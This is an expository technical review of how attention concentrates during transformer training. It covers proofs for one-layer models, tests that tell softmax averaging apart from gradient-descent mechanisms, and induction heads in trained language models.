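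The total for a rare feature has the same form as in the balanced case, and the same concentration guarantee holds with the same high probability: after enough iterations, $(1-\text{Attn}_k)^2 \le O(\epsilon)$ for every $k$. Rarity therefore delays concentration but does not prevent it, because the loss is an expectation over all prompts and so rare queries always contribute to the gradient. A finite training set might contain too few rare queries.

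The separation into four phases also depends on $K$ being very large. In phase I, the proof limits $A_k$ to order $\log K/K^{0.02}$ and treats this as close to zero compared with $\log K$, but $K^{0.02}$ does not reach 2 until $K$ is about $10^{15}$. In the first step with three features, $A_2$ rises three quarters as fast as $B_{2,1}$ falls, so the early phases overlap.

### The experiment with three features

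The first version of the paper, from October 2023, contains only proofs. The version published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024 adds an experiment with 16-dimensional inputs, prompts of 60 tokens and three features. Huang and colleagues trained on 300 random prompts for 400 epochs (passes through the training prompts), once with the three features equally likely and once with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

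In the balanced case, the errors for all three features fell at a similar pace. In the unbalanced case, the error for the common feature quickly approached zero, while the errors for the two rare features fluctuated and took much longer.

Heatmaps show the average masses in the unbalanced run at epochs 10, 100, 150 and 400. For the query $v_2$, the mass on $v_1$ fell and the mass on $v_3$ rose between epochs 10 and 100. By epoch 150, the mass on $v_2$ had risen and the other two had fallen. By epoch 400, nearly all the mass was on $v_2$. Huang and colleagues infer that the fall in $B_{2,1}$ drove the early changes, since a rise in $A_2$ alone would have lowered the mass on $v_3$.

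The order of events matches the path calculated above, including the temporary rise of $v_3$. The inference about the logits is weaker, because attention masses depend only on differences between logits. A fall in $B_{2,1}$ produces the same heatmap as an equal rise in both $A_2$ and $B_{2,3}$. Recording the logits would have shown which ones moved.

Unlike the proofs, the experiment uses an extra feedforward network and the Adam optimiser. Adam rescales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients, so the relative speeds predicted by the update equations may not hold. Only about 30 of the 300 prompts have $v_2$ as the query, so the average for each rare feature rests on a small sample. The experiment is good evidence that attention still concentrates under these changes, and still does so later for rare features, but it does not test the iteration bounds or their dependence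 on $K$.

### Nonlinear functions

The single expression for the updates holds whether or not the labels are linear. For any function $f$, the logit of $v_n$ changes in proportion to $\text{Attn}_n\,(f(v_n)-\hat{y})(f(v_k)-\hat{y})$, averaged over functions and prompts. Li and colleagues build their analysis on this expression. The update to $A_k$ is of order $L^2\Delta^2\,\text{Attn}_k(1-\text{Attn}_k)^2$ times the probability of the query, where $L$ is again the functions' Lipschitz constant, which limits how steeply they can change, and $\Delta$ is the typical distance between features.

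They distinguish two regimes. Let $\delta$ be the largest deviation they allow between a feature's share of the prompt and its probability. In the flat regime, $L$ is at most of order $1/(\Delta\delta)$, and the loss falls to order $\epsilon^2$ after a number of iterations of order

$$\frac{K\log(K/\epsilon)}{\eta\,\delta^2L^2\Delta^2}.$$

In the sharp regime, $L$ exceeds that threshold and the number is of order

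$$\frac{K\log(KL\Delta/\epsilon)}{\eta\,\epsilon\,\delta^2L^2\Delta^2}.$$

Steeper functions speed up training in both regimes, because the labels of different features are further apart and a misplaced attention weight increases the loss more. They attribute the extra factor of $1/\epsilon$ in the sharp regime to the smaller steps that large gradients require. Both results assume balanced features, $N$ of at least order $K^3$ and $K$ of at least order $1/\epsilon$.

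Much of the effect of $L$ comes from scale, although Li and colleagues call the change of regime a phase transition. Doubling every label in the one-layer model doubles the prediction and quadruples the gradient. Training with a quarter of the learning rate would then produce exactly the same attention masses at every step as with the original labels.

In their Proposition 1, they claim that once the loss is of order $\epsilon^2$, a query $v_k$ has $1-\text{Attn}_k = O(\epsilon)$, and its squared prediction error is of order $\epsilon^2$ even for functions that did not occur in training. The conditions do not seem sufficient for this, because they only require each feature to have at least one other feature with a clearly different label. Suppose there are four features, and every training function gives $v_1$ and $v_2$ one label and $v_3$ and $v_4$ a clearly different one. This meets the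 requirement, but for a query $v_1$, attending to $v_2$ predicts the label as well as attending to $v_1$. If the features are perpendicular, the logits for $v_1$ and $v_2$ receive equal updates on average, and the loss can approach zero while each of the two gets half the attention mass. Concentration on the query's own feature follows only if every other feature has a different label from it in at least some of the training functions.

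Two steps in the proofs are also doubtful. The proof for the first phase assumes that the attention mass on the query's feature is of constant order from the start, but it begins at about $1/K$. Correcting this would lengthen the first phase by a factor of up to $K$ and make it consistent with the $K^2\log K$ of the linear case. The derivation of the updates also drops terms that vanish only when the features are perpendicular, but the paper presents the result for features that are only separated.

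Li and colleagues also ran an experiment with $f(x) = (L/c)\cos(c\cdot x)$ and $c = 0.5$. It used four features and 300 prompts of 100 tokens each, and ran for 400 epochs. The attention mass on the query's own feature approached 1 for all four features, before epoch 300 with $L = 0.1$ and before epoch 200 with $L = 1$. With $L = 0.1$, the loss fell quickly to about 1.0 by epoch 40 and then steadily to near zero by epoch 250. With $L = 1$, the loss fell in three stages, to about 0.6 by epoch 30, about 0.1 by epoch 110, and near zero by epoch 200.

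The attention results support the claim that concentration extends to a nonlinear task. The loss curves are weaker evidence about attention. As the function is written, its values never exceed 0.2 in size when $L = 0.1$, so a model that always answered 0 would have a squared error of at most 0.04. A loss of 1.0 at epoch 40 must therefore come mostly from the feedforward and output layers, which this experiment also includes. A further test with random quadratic functions and inputs from a continuous distribution again showed two stages for small $L$ and three for large $L$. The reported results include only the loss, so they don't show where the attention went.

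### When the output weights must be learned too

In Huang and colleagues' model, the value matrix passes on the labels correctly from the start, so attention receives a useful signal at the first step. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) analyses a model that has to learn its output weights while it learns where to attend. Sparse attention here means attention that falls on a few of many tokens.

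Their prompt contains $N$ random $d$-dimensional tokens, and the correct answer is $W^* x_N$: a fixed matrix applied to the last token, with all the others irrelevant. The model outputs $W\sum_i \text{attn}_i x_i$. It learns both $W$ and one logit for each position, regardless of what the token there contains. Under mild assumptions, two numbers that start at zero describe the whole of training. One is $w$, the size of $W$ in the direction of $W^*$, and the other is $D$, the logit advantage of the last token. Writing $a$ for the attention weight on that token, they change at the rates

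$$\dot{w} = \frac{a(\sqrt{d} - aw)}{d} - \frac{(1-a)^2 w}{d(N-1)}, \qquad \dot{D} = a(1-a)\left(\frac{w(\sqrt{d}-aw)}{d} + \frac{(1-a)w^2}{d(N-1)}\right).$$

Every term in $\dot{D}$ contains $w$, so attention cannot move until the output weights have begun to learn. They learn slowly at first, because the relevant token has only $1/N$ of the attention. Each then speeds up the other. The loss stays almost flat for a long time and drops sharply, and the time to escape the plateau is

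$$\frac{\sqrt{d}\,N}{2}\,\ln\!\left(\epsilon\sqrt{d}\,N\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the fraction by which the loss has to fall. During this plateau, a flat attention curve does not mean that nothing is being learned.

Repeating the relevant token shortens the plateau. If the token appears $r$ times in the prompt, its copies start with $r/N$ of the attention mass, and the plateau shrinks by a factor of about $r$. In simulations, Zucchet and colleagues found that the plateau's length varied as $N^{0.99}r^{-0.99}d^{0.49}$, very close to the theory. The same principle explains why prompt length does not appear in the bounds of Huang and colleagues. In their model, a longer prompt contains proportionally more copies of each feature, so the initial mass on each feature stays at about $1/K$.

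Repetition across prompts also shortens the plateau. If one particular vector takes the relevant position with probability $p$, the plateau is shorter by a factor of about $\sqrt{p^2d + (1-p)^2}$, which is 1.8 for $d = 64$ and $p = 0.2$. The model first learns the right output for the common vector, which gives attention a signal to learn from. Better attention then speeds up learning for all the other vectors. In the long run, however, the uneven data slow learning down.

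Zucchet and colleagues tested these predictions on two-layer transformers with four heads per layer. The plateau remained on a more realistic version of the same task, but its length varied as $N^{0.80}r^{-0.80}d^{1.29}$, so only the direction of the effects matched the predictions. They then used a recall task, in which the prompt lists pairs of tokens and the model must give the final token's partner. Transformers typically solve this with an induction head, which needs sparse attention in two layers. Both layers learned sparse attention at the same time, in a single sharp transition. The time to reach 5% accuracy grew as the number of pairs to the power 2.25, perhaps because each layer's progress depends on the other's.

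Repeating the query's pair within training prompts sped up learning by up to a factor of 4, and repeating some queries across prompts sped it up by a factor of 2, as measured on test prompts without repetition. Too much repetition harmed generalisation. When the query appears at least twice in a prompt, choosing the most frequent partner token is also a valid strategy, and it doesn't require matching anything to the query. Faster learning on repetitive data therefore doesn't guarantee that attention has concentrated on matching tokens.

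### What the proofs leave out

Fixing the value matrix adds almost nothing to the final error, but it does affect how the parameters change during training. If the value matrix in the model of Huang and colleagues had a trainable scale $\nu$, so that the prediction were $\nu\sum_i \text{attn}_i y_i$, every logit update would contain a factor $\nu$. Starting from $\nu = 0$, no logit would move until $\nu$ did. Recent proofs often keep the value matrix fixed. For example, *Learning Decision-Stump Thresholds in Context* (2026) trains just two parameters, both of which affect only the logits. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026), however, trains a value matrix together with a vector of logits.

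When a model has several heads, the attention mass in one head no longer determines the prediction by itself, because different heads can respond to different features. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses several heads that train together. At first the heads do not specialise, and then different heads align with different signals one after another. The paper also notes that in practice many heads remain redundant because they learn similar things. Low mass on a feature in one head may therefore mean only that another head has aligned with that feature.

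The largest gap in the theory is how several layers train together. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) reviews proofs about training softmax attention, and only two of them cover more than one layer. Both train the layers one at a time. Experiments by Zucchet and colleagues suggest that this omits something important, since both attention layers in their recall task learned together. In the one-layer proofs, the input vectors used to compute the attention logits stay fixed during training, but in a deep model, training the earlier layers changes those vectors. The attention mass a head places on a token can therefore rise or fall even while the head's own query and key matrices stay the same.

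## What concentrated attention shows about how the prediction is made

In the one-layer model, concentrated attention largely settles how the model reaches its answer: it averages the labels of the tokens that match the query. The attention weights depend only on the inputs, so the same average applies whatever function $f$ produces the labels. For a query $v_k$ with attention mass $M$ on its own feature,

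$$\big|\hat{y}_{\text{query}} - f(v_k)\big| = \Big|\sum_{m \neq k} \text{Attn}_m\,\big(f(v_m) - f(v_k)\big)\Big| \le (1-M)\,\max_{m}\big|f(v_m) - f(v_k)\big| .$$

If $M$ is 0.95 and no two labels differ by more than 10, the prediction is within 0.5 of the correct answer. The same bound holds for functions the model never saw in training.

When the features are perpendicular, this generalisation is modest. A linear function can produce any list of labels for $v_1, \ldots, v_K$ (with $w = \sum_m f(v_m)\,v_m$), so every function is linear on these inputs. The claim is more substantial in the setting of Li and colleagues, where features only need to be well separated and can outnumber the dimensions of the space.

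### Attention as kernel regression

Kernel regression predicts a label by averaging the known labels, with weights that fall as the distance from the query grows. A softmax head does this exactly when the inputs are unit vectors and $Q = cI$, a positive multiple of the identity matrix. The logit of token $i$ is then $c\,x_i \cdot x_{\text{query}} = c - \tfrac{c}{2}\lVert x_i - x_{\text{query}}\rVert^2$, and the constant cancels in the softmax:

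$$\hat{y}_{\text{query}} = \frac{\sum_i e^{-\frac{c}{2}\lVert x_i - x_{\text{query}}\rVert^2}\, y_i}{\sum_j e^{-\frac{c}{2}\lVert x_j - x_{\text{query}}\rVert^2}} .$$

The number $c$ sets the width of the attention window, the region around the query whose labels have an appreciable influence. Any two perpendicular unit vectors are $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so only two distances occur in the one-layer model, 0 and $\sqrt{2}$.

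The width of the attention window matters more when inputs are continuous and labels are noisy. *In-Context Learning with Transformers* (Collins, Parulekar and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case. A wide window averages out more noise but mixes in the labels of distant inputs. If every training function is constant, the best window is infinite and attention should be uniform. If the functions change very rapidly, the best head attends only to the nearest token. Low concentration can therefore be optimal for a well-trained head.

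Between these extremes, the best width depends on $\Lambda = nL^2/\sigma^2$, where $n$ is the number of examples, $L$ limits how steep the functions can be, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. Collins and colleagues prove that for inputs spread evenly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions, and functions made of two linear pieces, the best $c$ is at least of order $\Lambda^{1/(d+2)}$ and at most of order $\Lambda^{2/(d+2)}$. In five dimensions, doubling $L$ raises these bounds by factors of about 1.2 and 1.5. Steepness matters only relative to noise, since doubling both $L$ and $\sigma$ leaves $\Lambda$ unchanged.

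Experiments in five dimensions agree with the direction of these effects. During training, the query-key matrix grew larger when the functions were steeper, grew faster when prompts had more examples, and grew more slowly when labels were noisier. A head trained on linear functions also predicted cosine functions well if the two had the same steepness. Heads trained on cosine functions that were ten times too flat or too steep did badly on the same test. These heads learned a window width, so they carry over to new functions of similar steepness. A head that attends only to exact copies of the query isn't limited to functions of similar steepness.

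A head can also learn to ignore some differences between inputs. Collins and colleagues consider labels that depend on only a few directions in the input space. They prove, for noiseless labels or prompts with two examples, that the best symmetric query-key matrix of limited size responds only to those directions. Two tokens that differ only in an irrelevant direction then have equal logits. Attention mass on exact copies of the query would therefore be low, even though the head was attending to exactly the tokens whose labels are correct.

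### Does noise make concentration a mistake?

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* that concentrated attention is a poor strategy when labels are noisy. Their inputs are Gaussian, so practically no two tokens match, and a head that puts most of its weight on a few neighbours carries the noise in their labels into its prediction. For one regression task with $N$ examples in the prompt, the squared attention weights of the best single head sum to about $e/N$. When $N$ is 100, that attention is as spread out as if it were divided equally among about 37 tokens.

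They say that, by contrast, the sum of squared weights in the model of Huang and colleagues remains of constant order because the matching tokens dominate, but this confuses the attention mass on a feature with the weight on individual tokens. All copies of the query's vector have the same logit and share the mass equally, so the sum is close to $1/n_k$, where $n_k$ is the number of copies. The proofs of Huang and colleagues require prompts of at least order $K^3$ tokens, so for balanced features $n_k$ is at least of order $K^2$ and the sum is very small.

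Noise does lower the best attention mass somewhat. Take ten features with six copies of each in the prompt, and noise with the same variance as the labels. Adding the noise term to the error formula gives

$$\tfrac{10}{9}(1-M)^2 + \tfrac{M^2}{6} + \tfrac{(1-M)^2}{54},$$

which is smallest at $M \approx 0.87$. Even with this much noise, the query should give most of its attention to matching tokens.

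### A gradient step that uses the same tokens

A model that uses only matching tokens may still do something other than average their labels. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson et al., 2022) shows that a single attention layer without the softmax can carry out one step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. The step adjusts a temporary linear model $\hat{w}$ that exists only implicitly in the layer's computation, while the transformer's own parameters stay fixed.

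Start from $\hat{w} = 0$, with the loss $\frac{1}{2N}\sum_i(\hat{w}\cdot x_i - y_i)^2$. One step of size $\eta$ (here the step size within the prompt, not the learning rate of training) gives

$$\hat{w} = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N y_i x_i, \qquad \hat{y}_{\text{query}} = \hat{w}\cdot x_{\text{query}} = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_{\text{query}}) .$$

The last expression is linear attention, in which the raw match between two inputs multiplies the label directly. These coefficients can be negative, and they need not sum to 1. For perpendicular unit vectors, $x_i \cdot x_{\text{query}}$ is 1 for a matching token and 0 for any other, so

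$$\hat{y}_{\text{query}} = \eta\,\frac{n_k}{N}\,\langle w, v_k\rangle .$$

(Huang and colleagues write $|\mathcal{V}_k|$ for $n_k$.) Only matching tokens contribute, whatever the step size $\eta$. When $\eta$ is tiny, the prediction is close to zero, even though matching tokens still have 100% of the total coefficient. In softmax attention, however, the weights sum to 1, so the prediction must equal the correct label when all the weight is on matching tokens.

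Training can produce this mechanism. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a linear attention layer on regression prompts with ten examples in ten dimensions and compared it with one gradient descent step whose size they had tuned. The two had the same loss and made nearly the same predictions, and their losses still matched when the inputs were scaled differently than in training. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that, for linear-regression data, one-layer linear attention that minimises the training loss implements one such step. Both results concern linear attention, and von Oswald and colleagues expect their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

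If a prompt contains exactly $N/K$ copies of every feature, a step of size $\eta = K$ predicts the correct label, and so does fully concentrated softmax attention. Distinguishing the two mechanisms requires changing the prompt.

### Changing the prompt to tell the mechanisms apart

In one example, a prompt has 60 tokens, six of which match the query, and the labels of the others average zero. With a logit advantage of 5.14 for the matching tokens, the softmax head places 0.95 of its attention mass on them. With $\eta = 10$, the gradient step's prediction is exactly right.

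Replacing six of the other tokens with copies of the query's example raises the number of matching tokens from 6 to 12 out of 60. Because there are also fewer competing tokens, the odds for the softmax mass on the matching tokens more than double, from 19:1 to about 43:1, but the mass itself rises only from 0.95 to about 0.98. The softmax prediction therefore rises from 95% to 98% of the correct label, while the linear prediction doubles to twice the correct label.

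This works only if the total stays at 60. Repeating the whole prompt would not change the softmax prediction. It would also not change the gradient step, because the factor $1/N$ cancels the extra copies.

A single gradient step is less accurate on this task because its output depends on how many tokens match the query. If each of the 60 tokens has a 10% chance of matching, that number varies from prompt to prompt. Even with the best step size, the expected squared error is 0.13, compared with 1 for always answering 0.

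This test identifies a single gradient step but not gradient descent in general. After $t$ steps, the prediction is

$$\Big(1 - \big(1 - \eta\,n_k/N\big)^t\Big)\langle w, v_k\rangle ,$$

because every step removes the same fraction of the remaining error. With $\eta = 2$ and 20 steps, the prediction is 0.99 of the correct label for six matching tokens and 1.00 for 12. By counts alone, an analyst could not distinguish this from a softmax average.

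A head could also put its whole mass of 0.95 on a single matching token, perhaps the most recent one, and copy that token's label. In a consistent prompt, all six matching labels are equal, so copying and averaging give the same prediction. Adding 1 to each matching label in turn, while keeping the others at their original values, distinguishes the two. Averaging changes the prediction by about 0.16 every time, whereas copying changes it by 0.95 for one token and hardly at all for the other five.

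The attention weights would also reveal copying in a one-layer model. The label test is more useful in a deeper model because it measures the effect on the final answer, wherever in the model the choice among tokens happens. It does not distinguish a softmax average from a gradient step, because each label also has a coefficient of $\eta/N \approx 0.17$ in a gradient step.

One test removes the query's feature from the prompt by replacing all six matching tokens with tokens that have other features. Softmax weights must still sum to 1, so if the off-target logits are equal, the head returns the plain average of the irrelevant labels. Linear attention returns zero, because every match is zero. The irrelevant labels must therefore have a nonzero average for the two predictions to differ. If they average 2, for example, softmax attention predicts 2 and linear attention predicts 0. Many gradient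 steps also give zero, since no example moves $\hat{w}$ in the direction of the missing feature, so this is the test that distinguishes them from a softmax average.

| Mechanism | Share of weight on matching tokens, 6 matches | Prediction ÷ correct label, 6 matches | Prediction ÷ correct label, 12 matches | Effect of adding 1 to one matching label | Prediction with no matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
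| Softmax average | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.16 for each token | Average of irrelevant labels |
| Copying one matching token | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 for one token, none for the rest | Label of whichever token it attends to |
| One gradient step, $\eta = 10$ | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.17 for each token | 0 |
| 20 gradient steps, $\eta = 2$ | 1 in each step | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.16 for each token | 0 |

The tests are harder to interpret in a model with more layers, because the altered prompts may be unlike anything in its training data. For example, twelve matches is 2.6 standard deviations above the average count when each token has a 10% chance of matching, and contradictory labels for one input never occur in noiseless training. Changing the count only slightly and training with noisy labels would make an unexpected result easier to interpret.

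### Several softmax heads can imitate a gradient step

Softmax attention with more than one head can behave like linear attention. In *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, He, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained multi-head softmax models on linear regression with Gaussian inputs. A single head learned kernel regression. Two or more heads split into a positive and a negative group. The positive group gives more weight to inputs similar to the query, while the negative group gives more weight to dissimilar inputs, and the model subtracts its output. The logits in the two groups had nearly the same strength, and the heads' output weights summed to about zero.

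When the logits $s_i$ are small, each softmax weight is roughly $(1 + s_i - \bar{s})/N$, where $\bar{s}$ is the average logit. Subtracting the negative head from the positive one removes the constant $1/N$ and leaves a sum of labels weighted by $s_i - \bar{s}$. This is a gradient step corrected for the average input. He and colleagues call it debiased gradient descent and prove that it has a lower error than the best single head on their task.

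With perpendicular features, the same arrangement can use the matching tokens without concentrating attention on them, so the attention pattern can reveal little about how the prediction is made. If matching tokens have a logit advantage of 0.1 in one head and −0.1 in the other, six matches among 60 tokens receive attention masses of 0.109 and 0.091, close to the 0.100 of uniform attention. If the model then multiplies the difference between the two heads' outputs by 55.5, the prediction is exactly right (again with other labels that average zero). With 12 matches, the prediction is 1.78 times the correct label, and with none it is zero. Together, the two heads respond to the tests much as a gradient step does. Training might not find this solution with perpendicular features, where one concentrated head is already almost exact.

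### Long prompts

In a very long prompt, even one softmax head can behave like linear attention, provided that the inputs are Gaussian. Boursier and Boyer (2026), in *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, build their analysis on this fact. Suppose the inputs have mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, and the labels are $\langle w, x_i\rangle$. Weighting a Gaussian distribution by $e^{x^\top Q x_{\text{query}}}$ moves its mean to $\Sigma Q x_{\text{query}}$ and leaves its covariance unchanged. As $N$ grows, the softmax prediction therefore approaches

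$$w^\top \Sigma\, Q\, x_{\text{query}} ,$$

which is also the limit of linear attention with the factor $1/N$. If $Q = \Sigma^{-1}$, the prediction is exactly right.

The attended inputs are then centred on the query but are no closer together than the inputs in the prompt as a whole. In $d$ dimensions with $\Sigma = I$, their typical distance from the query is about $\sqrt{d}$. The average is correct only because, for a linear function, the errors on opposite sides of the query cancel. Changing the input scale here corresponds to changing the count for separate features. Such a test would not distinguish the softmax prediction from the linear one, because doubling the covariance of the prompt inputs, with the same $w$ and query, doubles both.

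Such diffuse attention does not generalize to new functions the way attention to exact copies does. Chen and colleagues' best single head uses small logits, then multiplies the averaged label by roughly $\sqrt{d}$ to restore its scale. For a long prompt in 25 dimensions, this gives the right scale for linear functions, but it shrinks quadratic terms to about a fifth of their proper size and enlarges a constant term to five times its proper size.

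It is less clear how long a prompt has to be. Boursier and Boyer bound the mean squared gap between the finite and infinite cases by a constant times $\ln N / N^{c}$, but $c$ depends on the dimension and the weight matrices and could be small. They also prove that a softmax layer trained on long enough prompts gets arbitrarily close to the best possible error on linear regression, but they give no rate for this. Chen and colleagues derive the same linear approximation when $N$ is much larger than $d$, and note that it fails when the two grow in proportion.

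In five-dimensional experiments by Boursier and Boyer, the outputs and gradients of softmax and linear attention converged as prompts grew longer. Linear attention had lower error at every length, but the gap shrank with longer prompts. He et al. report an advantage for softmax, but they compare the two on prompts longer than those in training, where linear attention without a length correction gives outputs that are too large. Boursier and Boyer include the correction and train and test on prompts of the same length.

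Prompt length alone does not make softmax attention linear. In the one-layer model of Huang and colleagues, the inputs take only $K$ values, and a longer prompt only brings each feature's share of the tokens closer to its probability. With a logit advantage of 5.14, a feature with a 10% share of the tokens has an attention mass of 0.95, whether the prompt has 60 tokens or 60 million. Doubling that share raises the mass to 0.98 at either length, so the count test still distinguishes the softmax average from a single gradient step.

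## Attention-matching scores in trained language models

In the one-layer model, each prompt token contains both an input and its label, so a head that attends to a matching input also receives the label. In ordinary text, the two are in separate tokens. When a passage contains "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again, the earlier "Mrs" matches the current token, but the useful token is "Dursley". The relevant measure is therefore the attention mass on successors, the tokens that came right after earlier copies of the current token.

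A head in the first layer cannot pick out successors by content. Its logit for "Dursley" depends only on the vectors at "Dursley" and the current "Mrs", and the vector at "Dursley" does not yet contain any information about the word before it. Another head has to copy that information there first.

### The two-head induction circuit

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, study a pair of heads that solves this problem. On the sequence A B … A, the pair works as follows:

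1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from B to the A before it and adds A's identity to the residual stream at B. The vector there now encodes both the current token, B, and the preceding one, A.
2. In a later layer, an induction head at the final A builds its query from A. Its key matrix reads the part of each vector that the previous-token head wrote, so the best match is the position whose preceding token was A. That position is B.
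3. The induction head puts most of its attention weight on B. Its value and output matrices pass on B's own identity, which makes the model more likely to predict B.

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, reduces the circuit to a few numbers. Take a prompt of $N$ item–label pairs followed by a query that matches one of the items. Let $c_1$ be the strength of the first head's preference for the previous token, and $c_2$ the strength of the second head's match. The attention weight from the query to the correct label is then approximately

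$$a = \frac{e^{y}}{e^{y} + 2N}, \qquad y = c_2\,\frac{e^{c_1}}{e^{c_1} + N}.$$

The fraction in $y$ is the weight that the correct label gives to its own item in the first layer. With eight pairs and $c_2 = 10$, the correct label gets 0.16 of the query's attention if $c_1 = 0$ and 0.999 if $c_1 = 5$. The induction head's parameters are the same in both cases, so a change in an earlier head alone can concentrate its attention.

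The same attention pattern can come from a different circuit. Olsson and colleagues report evidence that some heads in GPT-2 use token positions. An earlier head attends from the final A to the first A and copies its position, and a later head then attends to the next position. Both circuits put the attention weight on B, so the weight alone isn't enough to identify the circuit.

Some theoretical work addresses how training arrives at such a circuit. In *Unveiling Induction Heads*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues prove that gradient flow (gradient descent in infinitely small steps) leads a transformer with two attention layers to a generalised induction head. Their training sequences are Markov chains in which each token depends on a fixed number of preceding ones.

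### The induction score

Natural text is a poor place to look for induction heads, because "Dursley" may attract attention for reasons that have nothing to do with the earlier "Mrs". The usual test therefore shows the model 50 random tokens and then the same 50 again. A token at position $i$ in the second copy first occurred at position $i - 50$, and the successor of that first occurrence is at $i - 49$. A head's induction score is its average attention weight on these successors:

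$$S = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=51}^{100} a_{i,\,i-49} .$$

*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) uses this version, which follows the TransformerLens library. The paper's printed formula divides the 50 terms by 49. A head that spread its attention evenly over all available positions would score 0.014.

Each token in the second copy has exactly one earlier successor, so the largest weight and the attention mass are equal for a perfect head. Olsson and colleagues instead repeat 25 random tokens four times. Each token in the fourth copy has three earlier successors, and a head might divide its attention among them. The comparable quantity is then the sum of the three weights, for the same reason that the one-layer model required a sum over copies of a feature.

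Every successor is exactly 49 positions back, so a head that always attended 49 positions back would score 1 without matching anything. Training is unlikely to produce such a head, but varying the length of the random block would rule out this possibility. Similarly, the GPT-2 head that scored highest on grammatical dependencies did so merely by attending to the previous token.

Olsson and colleagues also require an induction head to copy, which means its output must favour the token it attends to. They score copying separately, on a scale from −1 to 1, and one head in a 40-layer model scores only 0.20 on it despite a matching score of 0.85. When a prompt gives the same sentence in English, French and German, this head attends to the word in an earlier language that corresponds to the next word. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process its output further.

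Exact matching also leaves out part of what an induction head attends to. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes replacing the attention weights in two-layer models with idealised ones. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the increase in loss caused by removing the previous-token head. For the induction head, attention restricted to the first token and to tokens that directly follow an earlier copy of the current token recovered about 65%. Extending the rule to cases where the last two tokens match recovered another 10%. About a quarter of the head's contribution came from attention that these rules don't describe.

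### The jump during training

Olsson and colleagues tracked matching scores during the training of 34 language models with 1 to 40 layers. They also measured how much each model gains from a longer text, by subtracting its loss at the 500th token from its loss at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this gain rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. A nat is the unit of loss when logarithms are natural, and a gain of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, using a geometric average. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the gain then stayed about constant. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, showed neither change.

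Individual predictions changed as one would expect from induction. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "Dursleys", which had already appeared several times. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs". The second change is more informative because many kinds of learning could improve a prediction, while copying what followed earlier instances of a word explains why this particular prediction got worse.

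Still, two curves can rise together without one causing the other. The new attention pattern may improve the predictions, or a third change may produce both. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the models may learn at this point to combine heads across layers, which would allow induction heads and other mechanisms to form simultaneously. The use of a head's output can also affect where the head attends, since the head receives little gradient until the rest of the model makes some use of that output.

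The number of models also adds less evidence than it seems to, because Olsson and colleagues trained them all on the same tokens in the same order, apart from some experiments with a different dataset. Something in the data could therefore have set the timing of the transition for all of them, though the small models trained on other data did go through the same transition. For the largest models, they saved only 14 or 15 snapshots, so events that happened between two consecutive snapshots look simultaneous.

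A change to the architecture gives stronger evidence. Olsson and colleagues let each head blend the key at every position with the key before it:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma\, k_j + (1-\sigma)\, k_{j-1},$$

where training sets a separate $\sigma$ between 0 and 1 for each head. A successor's key now includes information about the preceding token from the start, so a single layer is enough for an induction head. With this change, one-layer models gained from longer texts too, and deeper models did so earlier in training than before. Moving the point at which induction heads can form thus moved the improvement as well. But the blended key gives a head access to the preceding token for any purpose, so it might also have sped up other mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues regard the experiment as weak evidence about large models.

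The timing of the jump varies between training runs. Aoyama and Wilcox date it to the first checkpoint where the score exceeds a threshold. They place it at around 2 billion tokens in Pythia, an open family of language models with published checkpoints, and at around 64 million tokens in small GPT-2 models they trained themselves. The timing depends on the number of parameter updates as well as the number of tokens, so changing the batch size moves the jump.

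Aoyama and Wilcox also found a coincidence in timing that individual heads do not explain. A language model's word probabilities predict how long people spend reading each word, and this fit improves early in training but later stops improving or gets worse. On three of four collections of reading times, the fit peaked close to the jump, in models whose jumps occurred at very different points. If induction heads caused the decline, removing them should improve the fit, and removing heads with higher scores should improve it more. In Pythia-70M at 2 billion tokens, the correlation between a head's score and the benefit of removing it was 0.7 on one collection, but in the GPT-2 models it was mostly negative. None of the correlations in the study remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

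### Attention to the label of the matching example

Classification tasks make it easier to say which tokens a model should attend to, because the experimenter knows which label belongs to the example that matches the query. Reddy's prompts contain eight item–label pairs, with 32 possible labels, followed by a query item whose class appears among the pairs. The model has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a classifier. In the runs that track attention, most prompts use new classes with random labels, so the model cannot rely on memorised labels for those prompts.

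Reddy measures how much of the query's second-layer attention falls on all eight labels together and how much falls on the correct label, and also measures first-layer attention to the previous token. Accuracy rises slowly and then jumps. During the slow phase, total attention to the labels increases and the model learns to answer with one of the labels in the prompt, which raises its chance of guessing correctly from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. Attention to the correct label and to the previous token rises only at the jump. All six runs, from different random starting points, followed nearly the same course.

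This order suggests that attending to labels in general is a step towards attending to the right one. Reddy tested this with a reduced model whose attention has three trainable parameters, one of which controls how much more the query attends to labels than to items. The jump still happened when that parameter was fixed at zero. So in the reduced model, general attention to labels can come before the jump but isn't necessary for it.

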